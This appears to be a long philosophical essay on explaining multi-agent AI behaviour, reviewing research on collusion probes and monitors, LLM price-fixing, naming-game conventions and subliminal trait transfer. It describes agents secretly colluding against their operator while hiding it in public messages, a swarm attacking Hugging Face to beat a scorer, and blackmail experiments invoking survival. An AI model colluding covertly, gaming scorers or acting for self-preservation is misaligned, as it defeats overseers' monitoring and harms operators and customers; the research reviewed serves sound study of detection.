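Groups of AI agents are much easier to study than groups of people in one respect, because many of the members may be copies of the same model. Nearly all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on one research model. If researchers had discovered, for instance, that this model tends to give up its objections when its peers disagree, they would have learned something about hundreds of agents at once. They would also need to calculate the J-lens only once to use it on every copy.

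But the shared weights can't explain why the copies behaved differently. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, describe an agent's activations as

h = φ_W(context, X),

where W is the weights, the context is what the agent has received, and X is what the agent itself has written. For two copies, W is the same. If one joins the attack and the other doesn't, the difference must come from what they had read and written so far, or from the random draws and small rounding differences.

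The weights are still part of the explanation because they determine what a given context makes an agent likely to do. A rule such as "join if enough peers have joined" would be in the weights of every copy, while the context would show whether enough peers had joined. An investigator needs both to explain one agent's choice, so the parts of the transcripts that resets erased would hinder even someone who understood the research model perfectly.

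Reading the activations of so many agents would also take far longer than reading their messages. If the lens listed five words at each of 40 layers, it would produce 200 words for every token. For the 3.9 billion tokens assumed earlier, a person would need about 27,000 years to read the lens's output, compared with a century for the messages. In practice, investigators would have to use software to search for particular words or examine only a few important moments.

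### Probes in groups of agents

There is still little interpretability research on interacting agents. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) approaches such systems through mechanistic interpretability. The most developed experiments in this area concern secret collusion, in which some agents work together against the interests of the group or its operator. They use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe only estimates whether the activations look more like one group of examples or another, and doesn't explain how the model works.

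In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) run a probe on each agent and combine the scores into a group score. In one test, agents play blackjack and signal to each other through public messages that look ordinary. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding groups. The best probe method for each model separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly.

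The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their best methods reached 0.99 to 1.00.

Mohsin and Rahman noticed a problem with how researchers had tested such probes. Every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. To find out, they simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. Some agents received the instruction and refused to follow it. These were the results for individual agents:

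| What the probe had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, with the published probe | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers, with a probe trained on both | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the context | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to join or refuse, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The published probe did no better than guessing. The retrained one looked perfect, but it was mostly detecting text like the extra sentence in the refusers' instructions, which said that they had decided not to go along. Only the last row compares agents that had received identical instructions and made their own choice. It suggests that the decision leaves a faint trace in the activations.

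As a monitor, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of the groups that weren't colluding. The best reader of the agents' public positions caught only 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for the group's secret aim in public. Access to the activations therefore helped a great deal, but if collusion is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 groups colluded, the monitor would catch 45 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

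The comparison also depends on which text the reader receives. The readers in these tests saw only the public messages, whereas the colluders had private instructions and, when there were two or more of them, a private channel. An operator who had kept full transcripts could have read both. Much of what the probe found in the activations would therefore have been available in plain English in a fuller record.

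Mohsin and Rahman ruled out that alternative in one experiment by training the secret aim into the weights of some agents and giving no agent an instruction to collude. Their probes still identified the colluding agents with an AUROC of 0.995, using only messages written before any of them had argued for the aim in public. The activations therefore contained information that wasn't in the text. However, the extra training meant that the colluding agents no longer had the same weights as the honest ones, so the probes may have detected some other trace of that training.

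Looking for a group is also harder than looking for one bad agent. Eight agents can form 247 possible groups of two or more, and with 1,200 agents the number of possible groups has 362 digits. Mohsin and Rahman use a statistical search that avoids checking each group. Rose and colleagues found that no single way of combining the agents' scores was best across all their tests, as they expected from their theory, because a few strong signals call for a different test from many weak ones.

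They also tested their probes on agents that had begun colluding without being told to. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in the transcript in only 2 of 229 cases, so a reader would have missed nearly all of them. The probes, trained on agents told to collude, transferred only partly to the uninstructed ones.

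## Effects between agents that no single record shows

An investigator could understand one agent's transcript and activations perfectly and still miss an effect that depends on how its behaviour fits with another agent's. Suppose the travel firm sends two employees to Madrid from different cities and gives each of them a searcher. Each searcher picks a morning or an evening flight with equal probability and takes no account of the other. The employees share a taxi if they land at the same time of day:

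| First searcher | Second searcher | Shared taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Morning | Yes |
| Morning | Evening | No |
| Evening | Morning | No |
| Evening | Evening | Yes |

If the accountant knows only that the first searcher picked a morning flight, the chance of a shared taxi is still 50%. Knowing only the second searcher's choice also leaves the chance at 50%, but the two choices together determine whether the taxi is shared.

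Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how much knowing X tells someone about Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Let X be one searcher's choice and Y whether the employees share a taxi. Each combination of X and Y has a probability of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits. Now let X be both searchers' choices. Each row of the table has a probability of 1/4, while p(x) p(y) is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so every logarithm is 1 and the total is 1 bit. The two choices together therefore determine whether the employees share a taxi, although either choice alone gives no information about it.

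A methodological individualist can reply that we can compare several records. With both bookings, the accountant can work out who shared a taxi without knowing anything else about the pair. Comparing records is enough in that case, but in some experiments on real models, researchers also had to run the agents again or examine their weights.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks when a collection of agents becomes an integrated group. His agents play a guessing game in which each proposes a whole number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

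Agents that all reason the same way do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. Ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so they can't reach a target of 97. If all ten agents respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 2, the total falls by 20 and may drop below the target. Some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The plain groups received only the rules. In the persona groups, each agent also had an invented identity, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The remaining groups received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

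He then measured how much two agents' current guesses reveal about the pair's next guesses, and split the total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; next guesses) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

Unique information is available from only one of the agents, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from the two together, as in the taxi example. Another measure compares how well the group's next total error can be predicted from its current total error with how well it can be predicted from the agents' separate guesses. Riedl also checked how well the group's next error can be predicted from three agents together.

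Short, noisy records can produce apparent synergy by chance, so he compared the results with scrambled versions of the same data. In one, he mixed up which agent had made which guess. In another, he shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke any alignment between them. He also removed the general trend over the rounds, since agents that merely improve at the same time can look coordinated.

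After these corrections, the typical group showed some synergy in all three conditions. The combined guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than chance only in groups told to think about others, and even there they did no better than the best pair among the three. Riedl thinks the agents were adjusting to the shared feedback rather than forming more complicated ties.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. On the test that uses the group's total error, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for emergence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so Riedl's tests could hardly confirm it for any particular group, although *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes them as confirming emergence.

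Synergy also isn't always useful. Plain groups had it without much coordination, and it did not predict success by itself. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as different contributions towards a common aim. He warns that cause and effect are hard to separate because both develop while the group is playing.

One agent's transcript can't answer these questions. If an agent lowers its guess from 12 to 9, the change may complement or duplicate what the others did, and its transcript can't show which because the agent never saw their guesses. Someone with all ten records and the target can calculate every one of Riedl's measures without the weights or the agents' reasoning, which strongly supports the individualist's reply. But a game ends when the group succeeds, and one group's record is usually too short to give a reliable answer. Riedl also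 had to run new groups with different prompts to learn that the instruction to think about others made a difference.

### How a population comes to prefer M

The Riedl experiment looked for structure within a group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found a preference that shows up only in a comparison of many groups. They used a naming game, which researchers had earlier run with people to study how conventions arise.

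In each interaction, the software picks two of 24 agents at random. Both choose a name from the same list of letters, which the software shuffles every time. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 otherwise. An agent remembers up to five of its past interactions, including what its partner chose. The prompt does not mention the larger population.

The researchers ran the game with three versions of Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the list had ten names, populations of each model came to agree on one, usually by round 15, though nobody had asked them to reach a general agreement.

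Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to Q and M. Populations tended to settle on M, even though agents with no memory chose between the two letters about evenly in all four models. Llama 3.1, for example, picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, not significantly different from half.

In its second game, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a name that had worked and switched to its partner's name after a failure. Overall, it still picked M about half the time. The difference appeared in the third game. In each row of this table, the two histories are the same except that Q and M have changed places, so an agent with no preference would have the same percentage in both columns:

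| First two games | Chance of picking M next | Same games with the letters swapped | Chance of picking Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose M, met Q; chose Q, met M | 84.8% | Chose Q, met M; chose M, met Q | 45.1% |
| Chose Q, met Q; chose Q, met M | 93.6% | Chose M, met M; chose M, met Q | 84.1% |
| Chose Q, met M; chose M, met M | 100.0% | Chose M, met Q; chose Q, met Q | 99.6% |
| Chose M, met M, twice | 99.9% | Chose Q, met Q, twice | 98.9% |

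Averaged over the eight histories, the chance of picking M is 56.3%. By these figures, more than three quarters of the bias towards M comes from agents that have failed twice, shown in the first row. If 56% of agents pick M, an agent that picks M matches its partner 56% of the time, compared with 44% for an agent that picks Q. Agents keep names that work, so M becomes even more common.

In a single transcript, an agent copies its partners and repeats what succeeds, which doesn't look like a preference for any letter. Combining all 24 records from one population doesn't help much, because some letter has to win even in a population with no bias. The bias shows up in how often M wins across many populations, up to 40 for each model in this study, so the researchers needed new runs.

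They did not need access to the weights. In one way the individualist is more right than the phrase "collective bias" suggests, because the lopsided percentages in the table describe single agents. An agent is unbiased when its memory is empty, but it leans towards M once it remembers two failures. A tester could have discovered this with one agent and an invented memory, although without watching the game she would have had little reason to try that memory. Why two failures push Llama 3.1 towards M is unexplained. An answer might lie in the weights, which anyone can download.

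Records of a settled population also don't show how easily its convention could change. Every agent remembers five successes with the same letter, whether the convention is fragile or very stable. Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the convention. Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any such agents.

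### High prices without messages

If sellers agree to keep prices high, a message log might contain the agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied sellers that couldn't send messages. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price of a product for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it wrote to itself in earlier rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

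In one version of the game, each unit costs a seller $1, and the first seller's sales are

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A seller that raises its price loses customers gradually, some to its rival and some altogether. These are the profits per round for a few pairs of prices:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
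|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.70 | $1.93 | $41 | $22 |

At $1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so economists treat this as the competitive price. At $1.93, the two together earn as much as a monopolist would. But either could earn more for a round by undercutting the other, so the high price is stable only if something discourages undercutting. In a cartel, each seller holds back because it expects the other to respond by cutting its price too.

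The agents' prices ended up well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much they charged. Agents whose instructions repeated that profit was important charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more, and sometimes more than a monopolist would. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly reports that prices depend on the agents' patience, and that a simple instruction to avoid collusion can lower them sharply.

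Fish and colleagues looked for responses to rivals in two ways. First, they fitted the equation

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

to the later rounds. For the higher-priced agents, δ was 0.10. If the rival had charged 10 cents less in the last round, an agent tended to charge about 1 cent less in this one. For the other agents, δ was only 0.02, and the evidence that it differed from zero was weak.

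The researchers also tested whether the agents' written worries about price wars affected their prices. They went back to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 reruns, the average price rose by about 4 cents, or 5% of a monopolist's markup. Plans about undercutting lowered it by roughly the same amount. So the plans influenced prices, though erasing the notes may have contributed.

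Neither test directly shows that a seller would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that prices move together even when each firm cares only about its current profit. In this game, such a firm would respond to a rival's 10-cent cut by lowering its own price about 3 to 4 cents. Fish and colleagues' δ of 0.10 is smaller than that, so it can't by itself distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

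Tran and Yu therefore copied a market while it was running. In the copy, they forced one seller to cut its price for one round, then compared the other seller's next price with its price in the original. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to $1.63. If the other then drops to $1.63 in the copy but stays at $1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. Both markets used the same random seeds to keep chance differences small. When the researchers made copies without a forced cut, 94% to 98% of answers agreed for models run on the researchers' own servers, but only 23% to 45% agreed for models used through OpenAI's service, so results from the OpenAI service were noisier.

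The value of the forced price cut is clearest in two small models that Tran and Yu trained themselves. One had practised against a seller that always copied its last price, and the other against a seller that kept undercutting it. Tran and Yu then paired each model with a copy of itself, and both pairs charged nearly the same high prices and earned nearly the same profits. After a forced cut, the model trained against the copying seller did not respond, so undercutting would have gone unpunished. The model trained against the undercutting seller matched the cut in full and made it unprofitable, but only in four of nine training runs.

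The complete price records of these two markets look alike. Combining the sellers' records doesn't help tell the markets apart, because neither record shows how a seller would respond to a price cut that nobody made. The individualist is right that someone who knows the demand formula and can calculate the competitive price level can see from the combined records that prices are high. She can also describe the missing response as a fact about one seller, but she needs a new run to find it.

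The evidence is mixed for the models that Fish and colleagues used. Tran and Yu repeated the Fish setup with GPT-5.2 in eight sessions, and on average the rival matched a 10% price cut almost exactly. But only two of the eight sessions had cartel-like outcomes, and it was unclear whether the cut lost money. Of nine models that Tran and Yu prompted without further training, only one punished price cuts. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so their notes would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

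A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) suggests that collusion can depend heavily on the sellers' shared history. Sellers colluded in three of the five markets. The researchers saved those three and continued each for ten rounds with both sellers kept, with one replaced by a fresh agent, and with both replaced. Prices were in the collusive range in all 30 rounds when both sellers remained, in 9 when one was replaced, and in 1 when both were. Customers didn't benefit, because the fresh agents started by charging more than a monopolist would. Three markets are weak evidence, but an investigator who tested a fresh copy of either seller could easily have missed the collusion.

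### A liking for cats in lists of numbers

Prices at least tell a rival something about the seller's intentions. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a preference from another model's output that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

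1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and the punctuation between them.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

A student model often picks the same animal as its teacher. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, an untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers, while a student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4%.

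Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how it could work. Suppose the model's tendency to write the number 7 is a, and its preference for cats is a + b. Training a teacher to prefer cats raises both weights by 1, so it also writes more 7s. A student that starts from the same weights learns to write as many 7s as the teacher, which raises a by 1. Its preference for cats therefore rises too, by half as much as the teacher's, although its training text contained no cats. In a model with different starting weights, a might affect a different preference, or none.

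Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started out differently. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some. They used small Pythia models, whose developers had varied both the random weights before any training and the order of the training text. This table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and how large the increase was for those students:

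| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians leave out the less successful students, so they exaggerate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. Shared starting weights clearly helped in these models but were not necessary. In OLMo, another model family, sharing only the training text worked slightly better than sharing only the starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its written numbers, teachers from the same model had no consistent advantage.

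Researchers still disagree about how easily the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a Pythia model. The effect can also depend on details of the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed a standard opening line, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and the sentence after it. A tester who left them out would have concluded that the student was nearly normal.

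All these students acquired the preference through training, which changed their weights. The experiments don't show that an agent would start to like cats after merely reading the numbers in a message. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) cites a preprint by Weckbecker and colleagues on "subliminal prompting" between agents, which would act through what agents read. Ordinary messages can spread a bias. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), agents answer one after another, and later agents treat the first one's reasoning as confirmation, so a slight initial preference grows. Someone who reads the messages in order can see this happen.

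In subliminal learning, a student model is trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that was instructed to like cats. The student's later transcripts show a fondness for cats, but its training file contains only numbers. The teacher's record includes the instruction but nothing about the student. An investigator with all three records could notice that both models like cats, but this could be a coincidence, or the student may have liked cats before the training. The researchers ruled out these explanations by training control students on numbers from a model without the preference, so they needed new training runs as well as the records.

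Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher used each number and generated random lists with the same frequencies. Students trained on these lists acquired between 40% and 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Anyone with the training file can count the numbers, but they can't tell from the counts alone that a surplus of some number means "elephant", because that depends on the student's weights.

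Researchers can learn much more with access to the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identifies a single direction in the student's activations that carries the preference. Adding this direction to an ordinary model gave it the preference, and removing the direction eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the changes in a student's weights to identify what it has acquired, without looking at the training data. This partly supports the individualist, since the preference can be found in one model. But the changed weights don't show which teacher the preference came from, and other data might have produced a similar change.

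A model's trait could come from a model several steps back. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports experiments that passed traits down chains in which each model learned from the one before. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones. The experiments tracked the trait by measuring how far each student's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction of the teachers'. A company that trains the last model in such a chain may have no records of the first.

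## What the gaps mean for explaining a group of agents

When records are too incomplete to explain what each member of a group did, investigators may explain the group's behavior instead. An investigator who can't say why each of 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face can still say that the swarm wanted to beat the scorer. Philosophers of social science debated this kind of explanation long before AI agents existed, and their arguments are useful for judging whether missing records make it any better.

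### Watkins and rock-bottom explanations

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins gave one of the clearest defences of methodological individualism in the 1950s. He accepted that an economist may explain inflation by citing full employment, but called this a "half-way" explanation. For a "rock-bottom" explanation, he thought, the economist must derive the large-scale event from "statements about the dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals". Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, quotes the passage at length before attacking it.

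Watkins took his model from physics. Dray (1967) explains in *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science* that individualists liked to compare a society to a gas. It is true that a gas got hotter because someone heated it, but we fully understand the change only with an account of the molecules.

A physicist doesn't need to know about any particular molecule, and Watkins likewise allowed explanations that attribute only typical dispositions to anonymous individuals. We can explain a rise in a share price by saying that most shareholders would pay more in the circumstances, without looking into anyone's motives. The explanation also doesn't have to show that anybody intended the result.

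Lukes replies that everything depends on what counts as a fact about an individual. He lists four kinds, running from the least social to the most. The last column gives rough equivalents for AI agents:

| Kind of fact | Lukes's examples | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Genetic make-up, brain states | Weights, activations |
| Psychological | Aggression, gratification | Persistence after failure |
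| Minimally social | Co-operation, power, esteem | Deferring to another agent |
| Institutional | Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | Approving a booking |

Lukes argues that an individualist who allows only the first three kinds rules out most of the explanations that people and social scientists actually give. Nobody knew how to explain an election from brain states, for example. If she also allows the last kind, the doctrine becomes harmless but pointless. People can cash cheques only if there are banks, so the social facts are still in the explanation and have "merely been swept under the carpet".

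The Lisbon ticket is a small test of this. The firm bought a non-refundable fare because no agent had instructions to check the conditions. An individualist can say this one agent at a time, since the planner's, searcher's and payer's instructions all leave out the check. But they leave out many other things too. This omission matters because the booking process needed a check and the firm had assigned it to nobody. The individualist can answer that "the process needed it" only means that the accountant and the traveller wanted it, and they are individuals too. That seems fair for such a small firm. But her explanation is longer than the one about the process, and it's hard to see what it adds.

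*The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* objects that Lukes treats the doctrine as a rule about which words an explanation may contain, which is not how individualist social scientists usually understood it. The philosopher Daniel Little takes a middle position. According to the same handbook, he wants every social fact to have "microfoundations", meaning an account of how people's actions produce it, but denies that such an account reduces the social fact to purely individual facts.

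### What ignorance can and can't show

Individualism is a claim about what a complete explanation of a group would contain. It doesn't imply that anyone can complete one, so gaps in the record don't refute it. Individualists were already defending the view in the 1950s for human groups, whose members are much harder to inspect than AI agents. Watkins, for example, could not observe a shareholder's thoughts, and he didn't think his doctrine required it.

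The failure of full inspection therefore weakens individualism less than one might expect. The conclusion of the argument from logged messages and readable weights was that an account of the agents leaves nothing for a group-level explanation to add. An individualist can give up every claim about what information is available and still hold that conclusion.

Not knowing what a group's members are thinking doesn't make the group an agent either. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, believes that some groups are agents, but gives the pedestrians on a street at one moment as an example of a collection that isn't. We know almost nothing about what any of them is thinking, and we would gain nothing by attributing a plan to the crowd. Similarly, when many of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face stopped at once, "the group decided to stop" would have fitted the record,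 but the investigators thought that an outside process had probably killed the runs. The group explanation is attractive in this case only because the relevant system logs are missing.

Opacity does weaken one part of Watkins's view. According to Dray, Watkins held that even someone who could predict and control social events wouldn't understand them without seeing them as intelligible human responses. This seems to mean finding the participants' reasons and seeing why their actions looked appropriate to them. Agents' stated reasons are less reliable than they look. In the blackmail experiments, statements about survival read like the motive but had almost no effect on what the models did. An individualist who insists on intelligible reasons may therefore have no rock-bottom explanation of such a run. She could settle for statistical regularities in the model's behavior, as many of Watkins's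 critics would have advised, but she would then be giving up the requirement that gave individuals a special role in explanation.

### Goals and beliefs are summaries too

A defender of group-level explanation can also make a subtler argument from opacity, that explanations of individual agents are simplifications too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* describes the doctrine as explaining social phenomena through individual actions, and those actions through the intentional states, such as beliefs and goals, that motivate them. Suppose an investigator writes that an agent joined the attack because it believed that a scorer would read its transcript. Her sentence is a simplified description of an enormous number of multiplications, which she has not read and could not follow. "The swarm wanted to beat the scorer" simplifies the group in much the same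 way.

If simplification disqualifies the sentence about the swarm, it also disqualifies the sentence about the agent. The individualist could appeal only to weights and activations, but her explanation would then leave out beliefs and goals, which Watkins had called rock-bottom. Otherwise she has to allow simplified descriptions that work well, and it becomes an open question whether some of those describe groups.

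This argument seems right, but it doesn't really depend on opacity. Someone who understood every weight would still be summarising when she said that the agent believed something. The gaps in our knowledge only make it more obvious that this is a summary. The argument also undermines the claim that describing the individual agents gives a complete account, but it doesn't show that any particular description of a group is accurate. "The swarm wanted to beat the scorer" might still be a bad summary of agents that wanted different things, and some of them seem to have mainly wanted solutions.

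Individualists also need to know what the individuals are, which is rarely a problem with human groups because biology settles it in ordinary cases. On 9 July, an agent in the attack handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent carried on coordinating. An investigator could count two agents, one agent that continued in a second run, or the shared model as the individual and each run as one of its episodes. The choice depends partly on what she wants to explain, since the shared model matters for explaining a common tendency and the separate runs matter for explaining who did what.

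A traditional objection to group agency is also somewhat weaker for groups of language-model agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's view that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas a corporation only behaves as if it had intentions. Nobody has shown that a language-model agent has a conscious mind, so its intentions may be of the "as if" kind too. If they are, they can't be a reason to give the members priority over the group.

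### Three programs with nothing hidden

To see what remains of the dispute when nothing is opaque, suppose the travel firm replaces its checker with three short programs. They contain no language model and use no randomness, and anyone can read all of their code in a minute. Each program checks whether a flight lands early enough before the meeting and whether the ticket is refundable. It votes to buy exactly when both its checks pass.

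The programs differ slightly. Program A wants at least 45 minutes between landing and the meeting, and accepts refunds in cash or vouchers. Program B also wants 45 minutes but accepts only cash. Program C wants 90 minutes and accepts either kind of refund. They receive a flight that lands at 10:00 for a meeting at 11:00, with refunds in vouchers:

| Program | Early enough? | Refundable? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
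| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every program is consistent, but the majority inconsistently accepts both conditions for buying the ticket and refuses to buy it. Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma, generalising a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in courts with several judges.

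The firm has to decide how to count the votes. It buys the ticket if it takes a majority vote on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it counts only the votes on buying. Disagreements like this need not be rare. If each program independently answered each question yes or no with equal probability, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations of answers. The two methods disagree when one program says yes to both questions, one says yes only to the first and one says yes only to the second. The three programs can fill these roles in six ways, so the methods would disagree on about 6 flights in 64, or one in eleven.

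A cleverer counting rule can't remove the problem altogether. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that for linked questions like these, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept every possible combination of consistent votes;
- give every voter the same weight;
- treat every question in the same way;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

Counting by premises gives up the third requirement, because it ignores the votes on buying.

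The complete record shows why each program voted as it did, and the code shows how it would vote on any other flight. Together with the counting rule, this is enough to predict every purchase the firm will make. Nothing about the members is unknown, and we don't need to posit a group mind to explain how their votes lead to a ticket.

But under premise counting, the programs' verdicts on buying don't determine the system's verdict. Suppose program C had answered yes to the first question and no to the second, as B did. The votes on buying would still be one to two, but the majority would now find the ticket non-refundable, so the system would not buy it. With a third question, about the budget, the system could even buy a flight that every program rejects. If each program answered no to a different one of the three questions, each question would still pass by two votes to one.

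Even a record that contains all the relevant facts doesn't settle whether the system judged the flight acceptable when most of its members didn't. An individualist will say that the counting rule is one of the "inter-relations" that Watkins allowed, so the explanation is still individualist. Lukes replied to this move that if an explanation may include situations and relations, it's difficult to see why anyone should call the doctrine individualism. Both sides would agree about every line of code and every vote. They disagree partly about a label and partly about which description best explains the purchase, and full transparency leaves that second question open.

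### Explanations that leave out detail on purpose

Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) gives the standard example of an explanation that is better for leaving out detail. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, one could calculate this from the position of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this calculation was either no explanation at all or a terrible one, because what matters is that the peg and the board are rigid and have certain shapes. Unlike the calculation, which covers only one peg, the explanation from shape also covers pegs made of other materials.

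The three programs are a small example of this. Under premise counting, the system buys a ticket whenever a majority answers yes to each question. For each question, four of the eight possible sets of answers have a yes majority, so 4 × 4 = 16 of the 64 combinations lead to a purchase. The explanation "It bought the ticket because majorities found the flight early enough and refundable" is true in all 16. A list of the six votes describes only one of them, and someone who read only the list wouldn't know which votes could have been different without changing the decision.

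Frank Jackson and Pettit proposed "program explanation" as a way for explanations at two levels to coexist. Pettit illustrates it with a closed flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule breaks the glass by striking it, but the temperature of the water makes it almost certain that some molecule will. In their terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack. A firm that gives nobody the job of reading fare conditions could be described similarly. One particular run of the searcher picked the Lisbon ticket, but without a check, some run was bound to pick a ticket like it eventually.

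These examples don't show that group-level explanations are always better. In a 2013 paper on individualism and holism in political science, Christian List and Kai Spiekermann tried to say when they are. They accept the individualist's claim that individuals and their relations fix all the social facts, but argue that a group-level explanation can still be indispensable if the members could realise the same group property in many different ways and its effect would be the same in every case.

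List and Spiekermann's condition is useful because some groups fail it, and earlier experiments include one group that meets it and one that doesn't. In a naming-game population that has settled on M, a newcomer will learn M whichever agents it meets, so the convention explains its choice better than a list of its partners does. High prices among sellers are less robust, since two markets with nearly the same prices responded quite differently to a forced price cut. "The market is colluding" would hide this difference, which an economist needs to know about, so she would have to examine the individual sellers.

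Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives another test, based on description length. Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing it bit by bit, even if the description gets a few cases wrong. Suppose 24 agents each choose Q or M 1,000 times after a convention has formed, and all but ten of the choices are M. Listing the 24,000 choices takes 24,000 bits. Specifying one place in the list takes 15 bits, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768, so the ten exceptions take 150 bits. The description "everyone chooses M, except here" needs those 150 bits and a few more to state the rule. The saving would be just as large for someone who knew every agent's weights.

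A group's behaviour can follow a real pattern, however, even if the group has no goal, because a convention or a missing check may explain the pattern. List draws this distinction, and says that workers who strike or villagers who cooperate don't form a group agent just by doing so. On his account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the ability to act on both. He argues that economists and political scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think these organised groups are agents.

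The argument depends on what "can't" means. If social scientists treat a firm as an agent only because they lack records of its staff, the argument rests on ignorance, and a complete record would remove the reason for believing in the group agent. List can avoid this problem if the agent-level description is indispensable for the reasons Putnam and Dennett give, because those reasons hold however much information we have. The description probably isn't indispensable for the three programs, because a few lines of code already predict everything they do. It might be for a large population of agents, but somebody would have to show that the group behaves as an agent would, and a short description alone doesn't show that.

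### Do the members do all the causal work?

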